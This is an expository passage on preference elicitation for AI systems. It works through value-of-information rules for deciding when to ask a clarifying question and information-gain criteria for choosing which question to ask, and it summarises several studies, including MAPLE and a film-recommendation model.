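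### When a question is worth asking

A system that is unsure of a preference can act on its best guess or ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a classic rule from decision theory. Let *V* be the expected reward of the best action under the current beliefs, and *V*(y) the same quantity after hearing answer *y*. The value of a question is

value = Σ P(y) V(y) − V

and the system should ask only if this exceeds the cost of the question to the person.

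Suppose the courier's customer has said "Take route A", and roadworks will close A tomorrow. With β = 1, the average weight on short is −0.19, so if the robot doesn't ask, it takes route C, which is worth 0, instead of the short route B.

The robot could instead ask, "Would you prefer the shorter route tomorrow?" An answer changes its decision only if the weight on short is +1, which has a probability of 0.23. B then earns 1 point more than C, so an accurate answer is worth an average of 0.23 points. The robot should ask if interrupting the customer is as bad as losing 0.1 points, but it should take C without asking if the customer is asleep and the interruption is as bad as losing 0.5 points.

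The question is worth only 0.17 points if customers with a preference answer wrongly 10% of the time and customers without a preference answer at random. If the roadworks last five days, one accurate answer is worth 1.17 points, because the robot can use it every day. A question about noise could provide up to 1.41 bits of information, but it is worth nothing for tomorrow's delivery, because B and C are equally noisy and no answer would make B the better guess.

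Poor calibration leads to bad decisions about when to ask. In Lin and colleagues' flight game, a correct booking earns 25 points, a wrong one loses 100, and asking for a description deducts 20. If the description is certain to identify the right flight, asking yields 5 points, so booking without asking does better on average only if the assistant is more than 84% likely to be right. An assistant that assigns its choice a 90% probability but is right only 75% of the time will book without asking and lose an average of 6.25 points.

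This 84% threshold would be wrong in a game with different penalties. Dong and colleagues likewise had to retune fixed confidence thresholds for each task and penalty. They compared these thresholds with the value-of-information rule in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Agents using the rule also asked more questions when more was at stake. In one medical case, an agent using it continued for several rounds after an agent with a fixed threshold had stopped.

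The rule did worse when the penalty for asking was high. In the guessing games with Gemini, it scored 1.38 with a penalty of 0.10 per question, compared with 2.28 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule should not do worse on average than never asking, so the model's estimates of how useful the answers would be were probably too high. The rule also looks only one question ahead and applies the same penalty to every question, although a tenth question in a row probably annoys people more than the first.

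The system can also offer options or confirm its guess. Dey and colleagues showed people 500 conversations in five languages and asked which reply they preferred. When the user's preference was settled, 90% of choices were for acting on it. When it was uncertain, 28% were for confirming it, 27% for asking an open question, 27% for offering options and only 9% for acting on it. However, the participants only read the conversations, so they didn't experience the interruptions themselves.

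### Choosing which question to ask

To choose a question, MAPLE ranks pairs of routes by a measure of uncertainty, then goes down the list until a language model finds a pair that the person could probably compare. The language model judges this from the person's earlier comments about which questions were difficult. If none of the top pairs passes, MAPLE asks about the highest-ranked one.

In simulated route planning on real maps, people could answer 64% of randomly chosen questions but only 43% of the top-ranked ones. Adding the language model to screen questions raised the share of top-ranked questions they could answer to 58%. The complete method had the highest accuracy on new pairs. Its lead was clear in route planning but modest in the household task, where screening added two or three answers over 30 questions.

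The formula for the ranking may explain why it selected such difficult questions. For each candidate reward *w*, MAPLE calculates how likely the person would be to choose A over B, and then averages

1 − max(P(A over B | w), P(B over A | w))

over the candidates. Suppose one candidate is almost certain to favour A and another is almost certain to favour B. An answer would distinguish them, but the pair scores close to 0. If both candidates make the routes equally good, the pair gets the highest possible score, 0.5, although the answer would reveal nothing. If the program follows the formula as written, it therefore favours pairs that are hard to compare.

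Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, avoid this by choosing the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer, and the second is how much of it would remain if the reward were known. A pair now scores zero if it is tied under every candidate and high if the candidates disagree on it.

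Language itself also contributed to MAPLE's results. Its accuracy in route planning after five answers to randomly chosen questions was between 0.85 and 0.88 with instructions in everyday language, depending on the language model, compared with 0.79 for B-REX. The lead shrank with more answers, so the instructions helped most at the start. The language models date from 2024. Mahmud and colleagues simulated all the users, so the experiments don't show whether real people would find the questions easier.

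Li and colleagues built a Bayesian program that chooses questions by information gain, then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to imitate it. In one task, the model asks a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films and then recommends one of 40 others. Training improved the average rank of the recommendation from 0.50 to 0.10, where 0 is the user's favourite and 1 the least favourite. The Bayesian program scored 0.07, and the best language model previously reported on the task scored 0.16. Models trained on questions chosen by information gain consistently did better than those trained on random questions.

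The skill did not transfer to a type of task the model hadn't trained on. A company with a short, fixed list of features may therefore do better to run the Bayesian calculation directly, as the film program does, and use a language model to phrase the question.
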